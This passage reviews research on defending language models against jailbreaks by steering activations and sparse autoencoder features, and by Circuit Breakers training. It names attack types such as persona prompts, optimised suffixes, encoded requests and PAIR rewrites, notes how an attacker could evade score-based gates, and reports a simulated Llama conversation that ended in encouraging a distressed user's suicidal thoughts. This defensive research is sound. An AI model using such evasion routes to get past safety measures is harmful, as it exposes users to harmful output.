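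Two later papers each tested CAST against seven jailbreaks, six of which were the same. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST raised the average share of attacks refused from 49% to 83% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 67% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 25% to 73% in Gemma 2 9B. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found smaller gains in the same models, from 45% to 63%, 41% to 42% and 30% to 34%. (These averages are calculated from the figures for individual attacks, because some printed averages don't match them.) Both papers used CAST as a baseline for a rival method, and they share several authors, so neither is an independent test of how well CAST can do.

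CAST also failed on harmless prompts unlike those used to fit it. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, all three models scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. In Llama, the rule steered any prompt whose similarity to the condition vector fell below the threshold, whether or not it was harmful, and most maths prompts fell below it.

Lee and colleagues reversed the condition so that a model refused all requests outside one category, which can be useful when a developer wants a model to handle only one subject. The rule also worked on categories missing from the fitting data, such as gambling and malware, because a request only had to be unlike the permitted category to be refused.

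### A map that is close to zero on benign activations

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the activation itself:

h′ = h + αΔh

Sheng and colleagues fit a separate matrix Δ for each steered layer. They want Δh to be zero for benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

To meet the first condition, they collect benign activations as the columns of a matrix H. The condition ΔH = 0 means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every benign activation. The vectors that are perpendicular to all of them form the null space of H. To find it, the team computes the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. If x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

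xᵀHHᵀx = ‖Hᵀx‖² = 0

so x has a dot product of zero with each benign activation. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. It follows that PH = 0, and any matrix of the form Δ = MP leaves the benign activations alone. The team then chooses M by regularised least squares so that MPh is close to r for malicious prompts.

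For example, suppose the benign activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Their third number is always zero, so the null space is the third axis and P keeps only the third number. Let r be (3, 0, 0), and let the one malicious activation used for fitting be (2, 1, 2). P turns it into (0, 0, 2), and M must turn that into (3, 0, 0). Ignoring the regularisation, Δ multiplies the third number by 1.5 and puts the result in first place:

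| Prompt | Activation | Vector added (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, used for fitting | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Attack used for fitting | (2, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| New attack, partly similar | (1, 2, 1) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| New attack that resembles benign prompts | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| New attack on the opposite side | (2, 2, −1) | (−1.5, 0, 0) |
| New kind of benign prompt | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |

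In both the example and the real method, the added vector always lies along r, because every malicious prompt has the same target. The least-squares solution therefore reduces to Δh = (u·h)r for some vector u, which is (0, 0, 0.5) in the example. This makes AlphaSteer ordinary refusal steering with its strength set by a linear score, u·h. The fit pushes this score towards 1 on malicious prompts and holds it near 0 on benign ones. If a new attack had a negative score, AlphaSteer would steer the model away from refusal.

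Real activations use every direction at least slightly, so the team treated the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this puts about 2,460 of the 4,096 dimensions in the null space. The fit used about 14,000 benign prompts and 2,000 malicious ones, half of them from the jailbreak collection JailbreakV-28K. The team removed the seven test attacks and the 100 test questions from this data. The tests therefore measure transfer to new types of attack, though the fit included other jailbreaks.

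The test attacks were AIM (a persona), AutoDAN (evolved prompts), GCG (optimised suffixes), Cipher and Jailbroken (encoded requests), PAIR (rewriting by another model) and ReNeLLM (rewriting inside a task). Results before and after steering were:

| Model | Attacks refused | XSTest answered | GSM8K correct | MATH correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 93% | 92% → 91% | 81% → 84% | 45% → 46% |
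| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 96% → 95% | 67% → 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% → 98% | 82% → 79% | 79% → 79% | 44% → 43% |

These are strong results for held-out attacks. The weakest was Cipher on Llama, where the steered model refused 63% of the attacks. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the original's about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if steering made no difference.

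These averages don't show how much the refusal rate depends on steering strength, or that some attacks need stronger steering than others. The team also tested Llama on FlipAttack, which reverses the characters or words of a request. At a strength of 0.4, the model refused between 0% and 15% of the attacks in three variants. At 0.5, the strength used in the main tests, it refused 84% to 100%. A strength of 0.1 was enough for it to refuse 99% of attacks from AdvPrompter, which writes natural-language suffixes.

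Sheng and colleagues also ran GCG directly against the steered Llama model for 200 steps. The model refused 95.5% of the resulting attacks, compared with 79.5% under the constant vector and 57.5% without steering. But an attacker who knew the method could also search for text that lowers u·h.

The protection for harmless prompts depends on how much ordinary use the benign data covers. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered only 58% of XSTest. With 1,000, it refused at least 99% of the prompts in every attack, including all of the Cipher prompts. The map seems to treat unfamiliar prompts partly as malicious, which helps against new attacks but causes over-refusal when the benign data is too narrow. But protection can extend to subjects missing from the data. Removing all the maths prompts hardly changed maths scores, except that Qwen's GSM8K accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

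*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which sets a separate steering strength for each token, reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen 2.5 7B, even though its original tests showed little loss on that model, so its performance may depend on the set-up.

### Strength that varies with the prompt

AdaSteer takes two readings from each prompt and uses them to set two strengths:

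h′ = h + α_r v_r + α_c v_c

The vector v_r pushes the model towards refusal. Zhao, Guo and colleagues compute it by subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answered from the average on harmful prompts that it refused. A second direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmless ones it answered, so a higher reading along it means the prompt looks more harmless. The steering strengths, α_r and α_c, are each a linear function of one reading, within fixed limits. Prompts further from refusal get a larger α_r, and prompts that look more harmless get a larger α_c, which pushes back towards compliance.

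The average readings in Llama 3.1 8B show why one reading isn't enough. They cover prompts that the unedited model answered:

| Prompts | Refusal reading | Harmlessness reading | α_r | α_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −75 | −17 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Cipher | −72 | −13 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | −65 | −26 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| GCG | −26 | −17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| AlpacaEval (harmless) | −51 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
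| XSTest (harmless) | −41 | 18 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

On average, AutoDAN, Cipher and ReNeLLM prompts are further from refusal than harmless prompts. A constant push along this direction would therefore tend to make the model refuse harmless prompts before it refused these attacks, as in the earlier example. Harmless prompts also get about as strong a push towards refusal as GCG prompts do, and only α_c protects them. Without that term, Llama still refused 92% of attacks, but the share of harmless questions it answered fell from 98% to 74%.

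The paper's formula defines v_c as the harmlessness direction projected onto the refusal direction. Both vectors therefore lie on the same line at each layer, and the second reading changes only how far the model moves along it. In an ablation consistent with this, the team replaced v_c with a reversed v_r. Gemma 2 9B then refused more attacks and answered more harmless questions than with the full method, though its AlpacaEval score fell by about two points.

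The directions came from very little data, with only 15 harmful prompts that the model had answered for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma. The team then tuned the strengths on four popular persona jailbreaks. One of the seven test attacks, AIM, is a persona from the same list, so it is only weakly held out. GCG, the encoded requests and the translations into languages with little training data are much less like the tuning set. Overall results were:

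| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless questions answered | AlpacaEval preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% → 92% | 94% → 98% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% → 92% | 95% → 91% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% → 86% | 86% → 93% | 48.3% |

The gains did not extend to every attack, and Gemma's refusal rate for GCG fell slightly, from 90% to 86%. In Qwen, jailbreaks and harmless prompts had similar harmlessness readings. Zhao, Guo and colleagues credit Qwen's good results to tuning, so they are weaker evidence that the second reading detects harm.

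These figures can't show whether AdaSteer or AlphaSteer is better, even though the models and most of the attacks have the same names. Before any steering, Qwen refused 92% of AIM prompts in the AdaSteer tests but 25% in the AlphaSteer tests, so the prompts or set-ups must have differed a good deal.

### Limiting drift from the assistant persona

A defence can also try to keep the model in its usual role instead of targeting refusal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a jester, a ghost or a reviewer, and averaged its activations over the replies to 240 questions. They then subtracted the average for characters the model fully adopted from the average for its default behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

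Steering away from the assistant end of the direction made the models more likely to identify as something other than an assistant. Ordinary conversations could also move them that way, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed a model to reflect on how it works. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted away from the assistant end over many turns and eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

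The team's remedy, activation capping, sets a floor under the reading along the axis. With v as the axis at length one and τ as the floor, the edit is:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

If τ is 2, an activation with a reading of 3 stays the same, and one with a reading of 0.5 rises to 2. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the cap works best at layers 46 to 53 in Qwen 3 32B. There, τ is the 25th percentile of the readings on a calibration set, which gave the best balance of safety and capability. A quarter of those readings were below τ, so the cap acts on more than rare extremes.

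Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading capabilities, both in conversations that cause drift and under persona jailbreaks. They built the axis from role-play instructions, not jailbreaks, so it did transfer to attacks. But persona jailbreaks work by changing what the axis measures, so this result doesn't show that capping would stop an encoded request or an optimised suffix. Capping might also interfere with harmless role-play, since a user who asks for a convincing pirate wants the model to move along the same axis.

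The floor also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal reading in another language is below the English floor, the cap changes ordinary replies. If it is far above that floor, the model can drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

### When each design acts on an unseen attack

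Constant steering acts on every attack, and needs only enough strength. The other designs depend on what the attack does to the activations:

| Design | What must be true of the attack's activations | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Similarity to the condition vector is on the harmful side of the threshold as the model reads the prompt | A prompt that matches ordinary instructions on this one measure |
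| AlphaSteer | Part of the activation lies outside the benign space and gives a clearly positive score | An attack inside the benign space, or one with a negative score |
| AdaSteer | The harmlessness reading is low, and the refusal reading reflects how strong a push the attack needs | An attack that looks harmless, since α_c cancels the push |
| Capping | The reading on the Assistant Axis falls below the floor | An attack that leaves the assistant persona in place |

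AlphaSteer has the loosest requirement of the four, because its score only has to detect something that benign prompts lack, not a particular kind of harmfulness. Encoded text and near-nonsense suffixes, which make up much of the test set, should meet this condition easily. A fluent rewrite of the request is more likely to stay close to benign activations. AlphaSteer's refusal rates in Qwen and Gemma were lowest against PAIR, the attack in the set most like such a rewrite, at 88% and 91%. The gap is small for 100 test questions, but it is in the expected direction. AdaSteer's seven attacks did not include PAIR, so its tests are weaker evidence about requests rewritten in plain language.

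## Defence trials that steer selected sparse features

A difference-in-means vector mixes refusal with topic and tone. Researchers hoped that a vector built from a few well-chosen SAE features would increase refusal with less damage to the model's other behaviour, but the first trials were discouraging.

### Amplifying one refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and examined its refusal of one request, which asked how to make a firebomb. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that reply. They amplified candidates from this group while the model responded to 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many jailbreaks, and picked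 the feature that most consistently increased refusals of the unsafe ones.

Their edit, called clamping, fixes the feature's activity at a constant c, decodes, and adds the reconstruction error back. If z is the feature's normal activity and d its direction, the result is

h′ = h + (c − z)d

Wherever the feature is normally inactive, z is zero and the edit adds cd. On most text, then, clamping amounts to constant steering along one SAE direction. The team compared two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding. All figures are percentages, and Crescendo is an attack that begins harmlessly and escalates over several turns:

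| Measure | Unedited | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU correct | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K correct | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

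Clamping a feature found in a single refusal made the model more resistant to other kinds of harmful request and to attacks spread over several turns. But the higher clamp value made it refuse two-thirds of the safe WildGuard prompts and more than halved its maths score. The team found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, accuracy fell in every subject category, and the steered model chose answer C much more often than any other.

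O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy to test whether the loss of accuracy was specific to refusal features. Accuracy sometimes fell further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to be active everywhere, whatever it represents. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B found a similar trade-off. Steering raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

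The choice of layer may have worsened the results. The team used the sixth layer because the SAE's training loss was lowest there, whereas most steering studies use middle layers. They suggested that larger SAEs might have more precise features, and that steering only when a classifier flags the prompt would avoid many of the side effects.

### Simple baselines beat SAE steering

Two months later, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the automatic labels on Neuronpedia. Each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

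score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly. On average, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) 0.615, difference in means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165.

The team also tried choosing each SAE feature by how well it separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the mean detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. As in Kwon's experiments on refusal, features that detected well did not steer well. Wu and colleagues attributed some of the poor steering to shallow automatic labels, and Arad and colleagues later raised the SAE scores by discarding features with little effect on the output.

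Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels. They matched features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others gets that label. With these labels and a separate steering strength for each feature, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites, though prompting was still better.

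This comparison somewhat favours SAEs. The researchers kept at most the 50 best-matched feature-label pairs from each site, whereas AxBench sampled from all labelled concepts. Their labels also improved the scores for prompting, which suggests the concepts were easier. Still, the features they selected steered better than random ones even under the original Neuronpedia labels, so better selection explains part of the gain. The researchers describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

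None of this work on AxBench involved jailbreaks. It shows that the usual ways of choosing SAE features are poor, but not whether a method designed around attacks would choose better ones.

### Choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

Assogba and colleagues, most of them at Apple, designed CC-Delta (context-conditioned delta steering). It selects features whose activity on a harmful request changes when a jailbreak surrounds the request. It does not use feature labels or need examples of refusals.

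The method begins with pairs of prompts, one containing only a harmful request and the other containing the same request inside a wrapper attack. In both prompts, the SAE encodes the activations only at the request's tokens, and the method averages each feature's activity over those tokens. It then subtracts the wrapped prompt's average from the plain prompt's, which gives one difference per feature for each pair.

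Suppose one feature has these invented values in eight pairs:

| Pair | Plain | Wrapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter discards any feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs, since such a feature probably reacts to the template rather than the jailbreak. Here seven of the eight differences (87.5%) are non-zero, so the feature stays.

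The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences lean consistently one way. It drops the zero and ranks the other seven differences by absolute size. The only negative difference, −2, has rank 2, so the negative ranks add up to 2 and the positive ones to 26. If each sign were a coin toss, there would be 128 equally likely patterns, and only three would give a negative total of 2 or less, so the p-value is 3/128, or about 0.023.

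That would be convincing for a single feature, but an SAE has tens of thousands. If none of 65,000 features responded to jailbreaks, about 3,250 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/65,000, and accepts the first k features. The example feature would pass only if about 30,000 features had p-values at least as small. With the 2,020 pairs in the real trial, a feature that responds consistently can have a far smaller p-value.

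The method then ranks the remaining features by the absolute value of their median difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the example, the median is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.9, so the score is 1.2. This ranking favours features that change reliably over those that change greatly in only a few prompts. The user chooses how many of the top features to edit and a strength α. While the model runs, the method adds α times the mean difference to each chosen feature. The mean in the example is 3, so with α = 2 the method adds 6 to the feature's activity.

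### Why the edit is one fixed vector

As with raising a single feature, keeping the reconstruction error makes this edit the same as plain steering, and the SAE serves only to choose the vector. If s is a list with the mean difference for each chosen feature and zero for all the others, the edit is

h′ = h + αW_dec s

Suppose the feature in the example has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the only other chosen feature has the direction (0, 1) and a mean difference of −1. With α = 2, the edit adds 2 × [3 × (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1)] = (3.6, 2.8) to every activation, whatever the prompt.

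Assogba and colleagues confirmed that editing through the SAE and adding the fixed vector give the same activations apart from rounding error. Adding the vector takes about 0.07 milliseconds per token, while running the SAE takes 13 to 29 times as long. Because the two methods are equivalent, CC-Delta is a form of constant steering, and its value depends on whether its vector disturbs harmless prompts less than other vectors do.

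### How CC-Delta handled new attacks

Assogba and colleagues ran the trial on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They chose the features using five wrapper attacks on half of 808 harmful requests, then tested on the other half with the same five attacks and seven held-out ones. Of the held-out attacks, one is a wrapper that imitates a list of labelled examples, five rewrite the request using different kinds of persuasion, and one rewrites it by splitting up its words.

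For the main comparison, the team took the contrastive method that Panickssery and colleagues had developed and adapted it to jailbreaks. This dense steering uses the difference between the average activations on plain and wrapped prompts, taken over all their tokens and without an SAE. The team took each method's safest setting within a given limit on the loss in any one utility score. The table gives safety scores out of 100 on all twelve attacks, with a limit of 10 points for the two steering methods. The last two columns show a reminder to behave safely, placed in the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service used as a filter on prompts:

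| Model | Unedited | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Reminder | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta clearly outperformed dense steering on Llama and Qwen, slightly outperformed it on Gemma 2B and matched it on Gemma 9B. On the seven held-out attacks alone, it had the better trade-off in all four models. The features therefore transferred from wrapper attacks to rewriting attacks, which the method can't learn from directly.

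CC-Delta compares less favourably with the simpler defences. The reminder did better than CC-Delta on Llama and barely reduced utility. The prompt filter was well ahead on every model, although the team did not measure how many harmless prompts it would block.

PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request up to twenty times in response to the target's replies, was much harder to stop. The table shows safety scores against PAIR with limits of 10 and 25 points:

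| Model | Unedited | Dense (10) | CC-Delta (10) | Dense (25) | CC-Delta (25) | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 39.4 |

PAIR is a good test of transfer because its prompts look nothing like the five wrappers. With the tighter limit, CC-Delta left most of PAIR's success rate intact and did worse than the filter. With the looser limit, it beat the filter on three models, but their average utility fell by 10 to 13 points. It beat dense steering throughout.

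Some of CC-Delta's lead over dense steering may come from the search for settings. CC-Delta has two settings to tune, the number of features and the strength, while dense steering has only the strength, so CC-Delta has more chances of landing just inside the limit. On Llama, dense steering jumps from almost no effect to a large loss of utility, so a finer search over strengths might have narrowed the gap.

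CC-Delta mainly harmed instruction following. With the 10-point limit, IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points in every model, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. IFEval scores fell almost linearly as the team increased safety. This makes sense because a wrapper is a set of instructions about how to treat a request, so a vector that weakens its influence could easily also weaken an ordinary instruction, such as one to answer in three paragraphs.

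On about 16,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from the over-refusal test OR-Bench, the share that the models answered fell more slowly than their IFEval scores did. The choice of contrast may help here, because subtracting the activations of two prompts that make the same request removes most of the request's topic, as in Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors.

### What made the selected features work

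Assogba and colleagues tested the parts of the selection method on Llama, where CC-Delta had its largest lead. When they compared all the tokens in the two prompts instead of only the request's tokens, MMLU scores fell sharply. When they kept the matched tokens but ranked features by the size of the change, without the statistical test, the trade-off also became much worse. With both parts removed, the model's output collapsed. Switching to SAE features is therefore not enough by itself, because choosing them carelessly did more harm than good.

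Matching the tokens by computing the dense vector only from the request's tokens did not help dense steering either. Safety stopped improving as the strength increased. The team suspects that most of the useful information in a dense average comes from the wrapper's tokens. The statistical test could apparently detect a weaker but consistent signal in the SAE's features from the request alone.

Effective defences usually steered tens to hundreds of features. This may help explain why amplifying a single feature in Phi-3 Mini reduced the model's utility so much, since one feature must be amplified strongly to match the effect of many small changes. SAE quality mattered surprisingly little. Across 13 SAEs for the same layer, neither the number of active features nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted the trade-off between safety and utility. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that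 sparser SAEs did not steer noticeably better on AxBench.

All of the top 25 features in Llama were less active on the request when a wrapper surrounded it, and 19 were never active in the wrapped prompts. CC-Delta therefore works mainly by adding back activity that jailbreaks suppress. It is much less clear what this activity represents. The highest-ranked feature's label is about freedom of speech and assembly, but other labels are about musicians, web links and healthy drinks.

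The features may partly track position in the prompt, because a wrapper moves the request away from the start as well as weakening refusal. Eleven of the twelve highest-ranked features had nearly the same average activity on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.1. This would be unlikely if they represented unrelated concepts, but could happen if they all respond to the same early token. Placing the requests inside harmless wrappers of the same length would test this. Even if position explains some of the selection, the resulting vector reduced the success of attacks it was not fitted to.

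### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) argue that adding refusal features is too weak when the model is already strongly inclined to give a harmful answer. Their method suppresses features that support the harmful answer and amplifies separate features that support refusal. Unlike CC-Delta, it selects some of its features anew for each prompt.

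The method first has the unedited model write up to 32 tokens of a reply, which the user doesn't see. This opening often shows what a disguised request is really for. The method selects the words in the opening that also appear in the prompt, excluding common ones. It then estimates how much each SAE feature raised the probability of those words by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of their log-probability with respect to that activation. The scoring favours later layers and penalises features associated with refusal or formatting. In Qwen3.5 4B, the method sets the twelve highest-scoring features to zero throughout the real reply.

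The refusal features are the same for every prompt. To get each feature's margin, Ding and colleagues took its average activity on 16 written refusals and subtracted the higher of its averages on ordinary and harmful answers. If a feature averages 3 on refusals, 1 on ordinary answers and 0.4 on harmful ones, its margin is 3 − 1 = 2. In Qwen3.5 4B, the method adds 5.5 times the margin (11 in this example) to each of two such features. It does this only for the first eight tokens of the reply, which is usually enough to start a refusal.

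An optional gate determines whether the edits apply. It averages the SAE features over the prompt and measures the cosine similarity between that average and a pattern that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team set the threshold so that the gate would open on at most 10% of the harmless prompts used for fitting. The gate closely resembles the condition in CAST, but it is computed from 256 SAE features instead of a single direction in the original activations.

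### Results on disguised requests

For the main test, the team built GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks such as writing a novel or auditing a company's security. Each comes with a harmless request in a similar setting. They used 600 of the harmful requests for fitting and 300 for testing. A judge model put each reply into one of four classes: harmful, refusal, safe without a refusal, or collapsed, meaning empty, repetitive or incoherent. These are the percentages for Qwen3.5 4B:

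| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe | Collapsed | MMLU-Pro correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Random features set to zero | 90.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| CorrSteer | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 | 46.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

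REINS gave by far the most refusals and the fewest harmful replies. Two other judge models scored 25.3% and 20.0% of its replies as harmful, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. Both halves of the method contributed. Suppression alone turned many harmful replies into safe replies that weren't refusals, and amplification alone produced more refusals but left many harmful replies.

The MMLU-Pro scores understate the side effects of REINS without its gate. They come from only 70 questions, and accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Without the gate, REINS changed 26.4% of the model's answers across these questions and 30 from GPQA, a harder science test. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 7.25 to 3.15 out of 10, and its refusals of the matched harmless requests rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. With the gate, only 0.1% of the multiple-choice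 answers changed, the MT-Bench score was 7.22, and the model refused 4.7% of the matched harmless requests.

The side effects are therefore small almost entirely because of the gate. It opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the harmless ones, but this test was fairly easy because the same pipeline generated the harmful prompts used to fit the gate and to test it. Like CAST, the gate could also miss an attack whose harm first appears in the reply, where the suppression step would be most useful.

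The choice of models also limits the result. Qwen3.5 4B and 2B were base models with no refusal training, so the trial mostly shows that an edit can create refusals rather than restore them. The team also adapted the test requests to the 4B model by having another model rewrite those that failed to draw a harmful reply from it. This raised the success rate from 78.7% to 91.3% before human checks and partly explains the high starting rate. The same requests drew harmful replies from the larger Qwen3.5 27B only 15.2% of the time.

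REINS also worked on the 2B model, which was not used to write the requests. Harmful replies fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, though 12.8% of replies collapsed. The effect was much weaker on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. Harmful replies fell from 82.0% to 51.7%, and refusals rose from 3.0% to only 21.3%.

The random control is very weak. The SAEs for the 4B model have 20,480 features per layer, but only about 128 are active on a given token, so fourteen features picked at random will nearly always be inactive already. Setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A better control is to pick randomly from the active features, as Prakash and colleagues did. The suppressed features do look relevant. Of the 25 that the method chose most often, 23 were active on harmful or manipulative text, though this is partly because the scoring penalised features for refusal and formatting.

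On three standard sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench), REINS cut harmful replies from about half to under 7%. REINS therefore transferred to new requests, though most of these were direct and so easier than GUISE. The team did not test optimised suffixes, persona jailbreaks or an adaptive attack such as PAIR, so there is less evidence that REINS works against held-out attacks than that CC-Delta does.

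### When broken output counts as safe

A model that writes nonsense gives no harmful help, so a judge that checks only for harm will score it as safe. With no limit on lost utility, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on all four models in its trial. But the models' fluency, which was close to 100 before the edit, fell to 20 on Gemma 2B, 6 on Qwen and zero on the other two. Dense steering reached similar safety scores, also through a loss of fluency. Circuit Breakers, a fine-tuning defence in the same trial, left fluency below 4 on three of the models.

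The REINS trial shows this because it counts collapsed replies separately. On AdvBench, CorrSteer, which amplifies features associated with the model's own refusals, cut harmful replies to 0%, but all of its replies collapsed. The unedited model had produced too few refusals for CorrSteer to learn from. On HarmBench, SAE-SSV, which learns a steering vector from a small group of SAE features, cut harmful replies from 57.0% to 19.6%, but 43.9% of its replies collapsed and only 6.5% were refusals.

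One way to correct for this is to leave out the collapsed replies and calculate the share of the rest that was harmful. On GUISE, this share is 91% (90.3/99.7) for the unedited 4B model, 80% for Refusal-SAE, 55% for CorrSteer and 27% for REINS. With this correction, Refusal-SAE's apparent reduction in harm falls from 25 points to about 10. The corrected figures are still imperfect, because the replies that collapse may not be typical.

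Refusal-SAE's poor result is also weak evidence about the method it is named after. O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature that caused refusals. Ding and colleagues cite their work for this baseline, but their version suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. That could weaken the model's recognition of harm, which refusal may depend on. On AdvBench, Refusal-SAE increased harmful replies from 49.1% to 66.5%.

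## Training that builds the edit into the model's weights

Steering needs a gate or a careful choice of features to avoid affecting harmless prompts, and someone has to apply it every time the model runs. Training can make the model's activations respond differently to harmful and harmless text, so the finished model needs no separate steering step. Researchers turn a finding about activations into a training objective by writing a loss that is high when the activations on harmful text lack some wanted property. They add a second loss that penalises changes on harmless text, then adjust the weights to reduce both.

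### Circuit Breakers

Jailbreak prompts vary endlessly, but every successful one has to bring the model to activations from which it writes harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, targeted those activations instead of the prompts. Let h be the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text, and h′ the trained model's activation on the same text at the same layer. The rerouting loss is

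L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′))

The loss starts at 1, because the two models are identical before training, and reaches 0 once h′ is perpendicular to h. If h is (3, 4), for example, an h′ of (4, −3) would do. On harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful text. The model's later layers receive activations they can't use normally, so the reply often turns into gibberish.

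A chat model that refuses a harmful request never produces the activations that the method needs to change. The team therefore removed the requests from most of the harmful examples, leaving only the harmful replies. The harmless set included ordinary conversations and safe questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3 it also included refusals, so that the model would keep refusing direct requests and the circuit breaker would act only when refusal failed.

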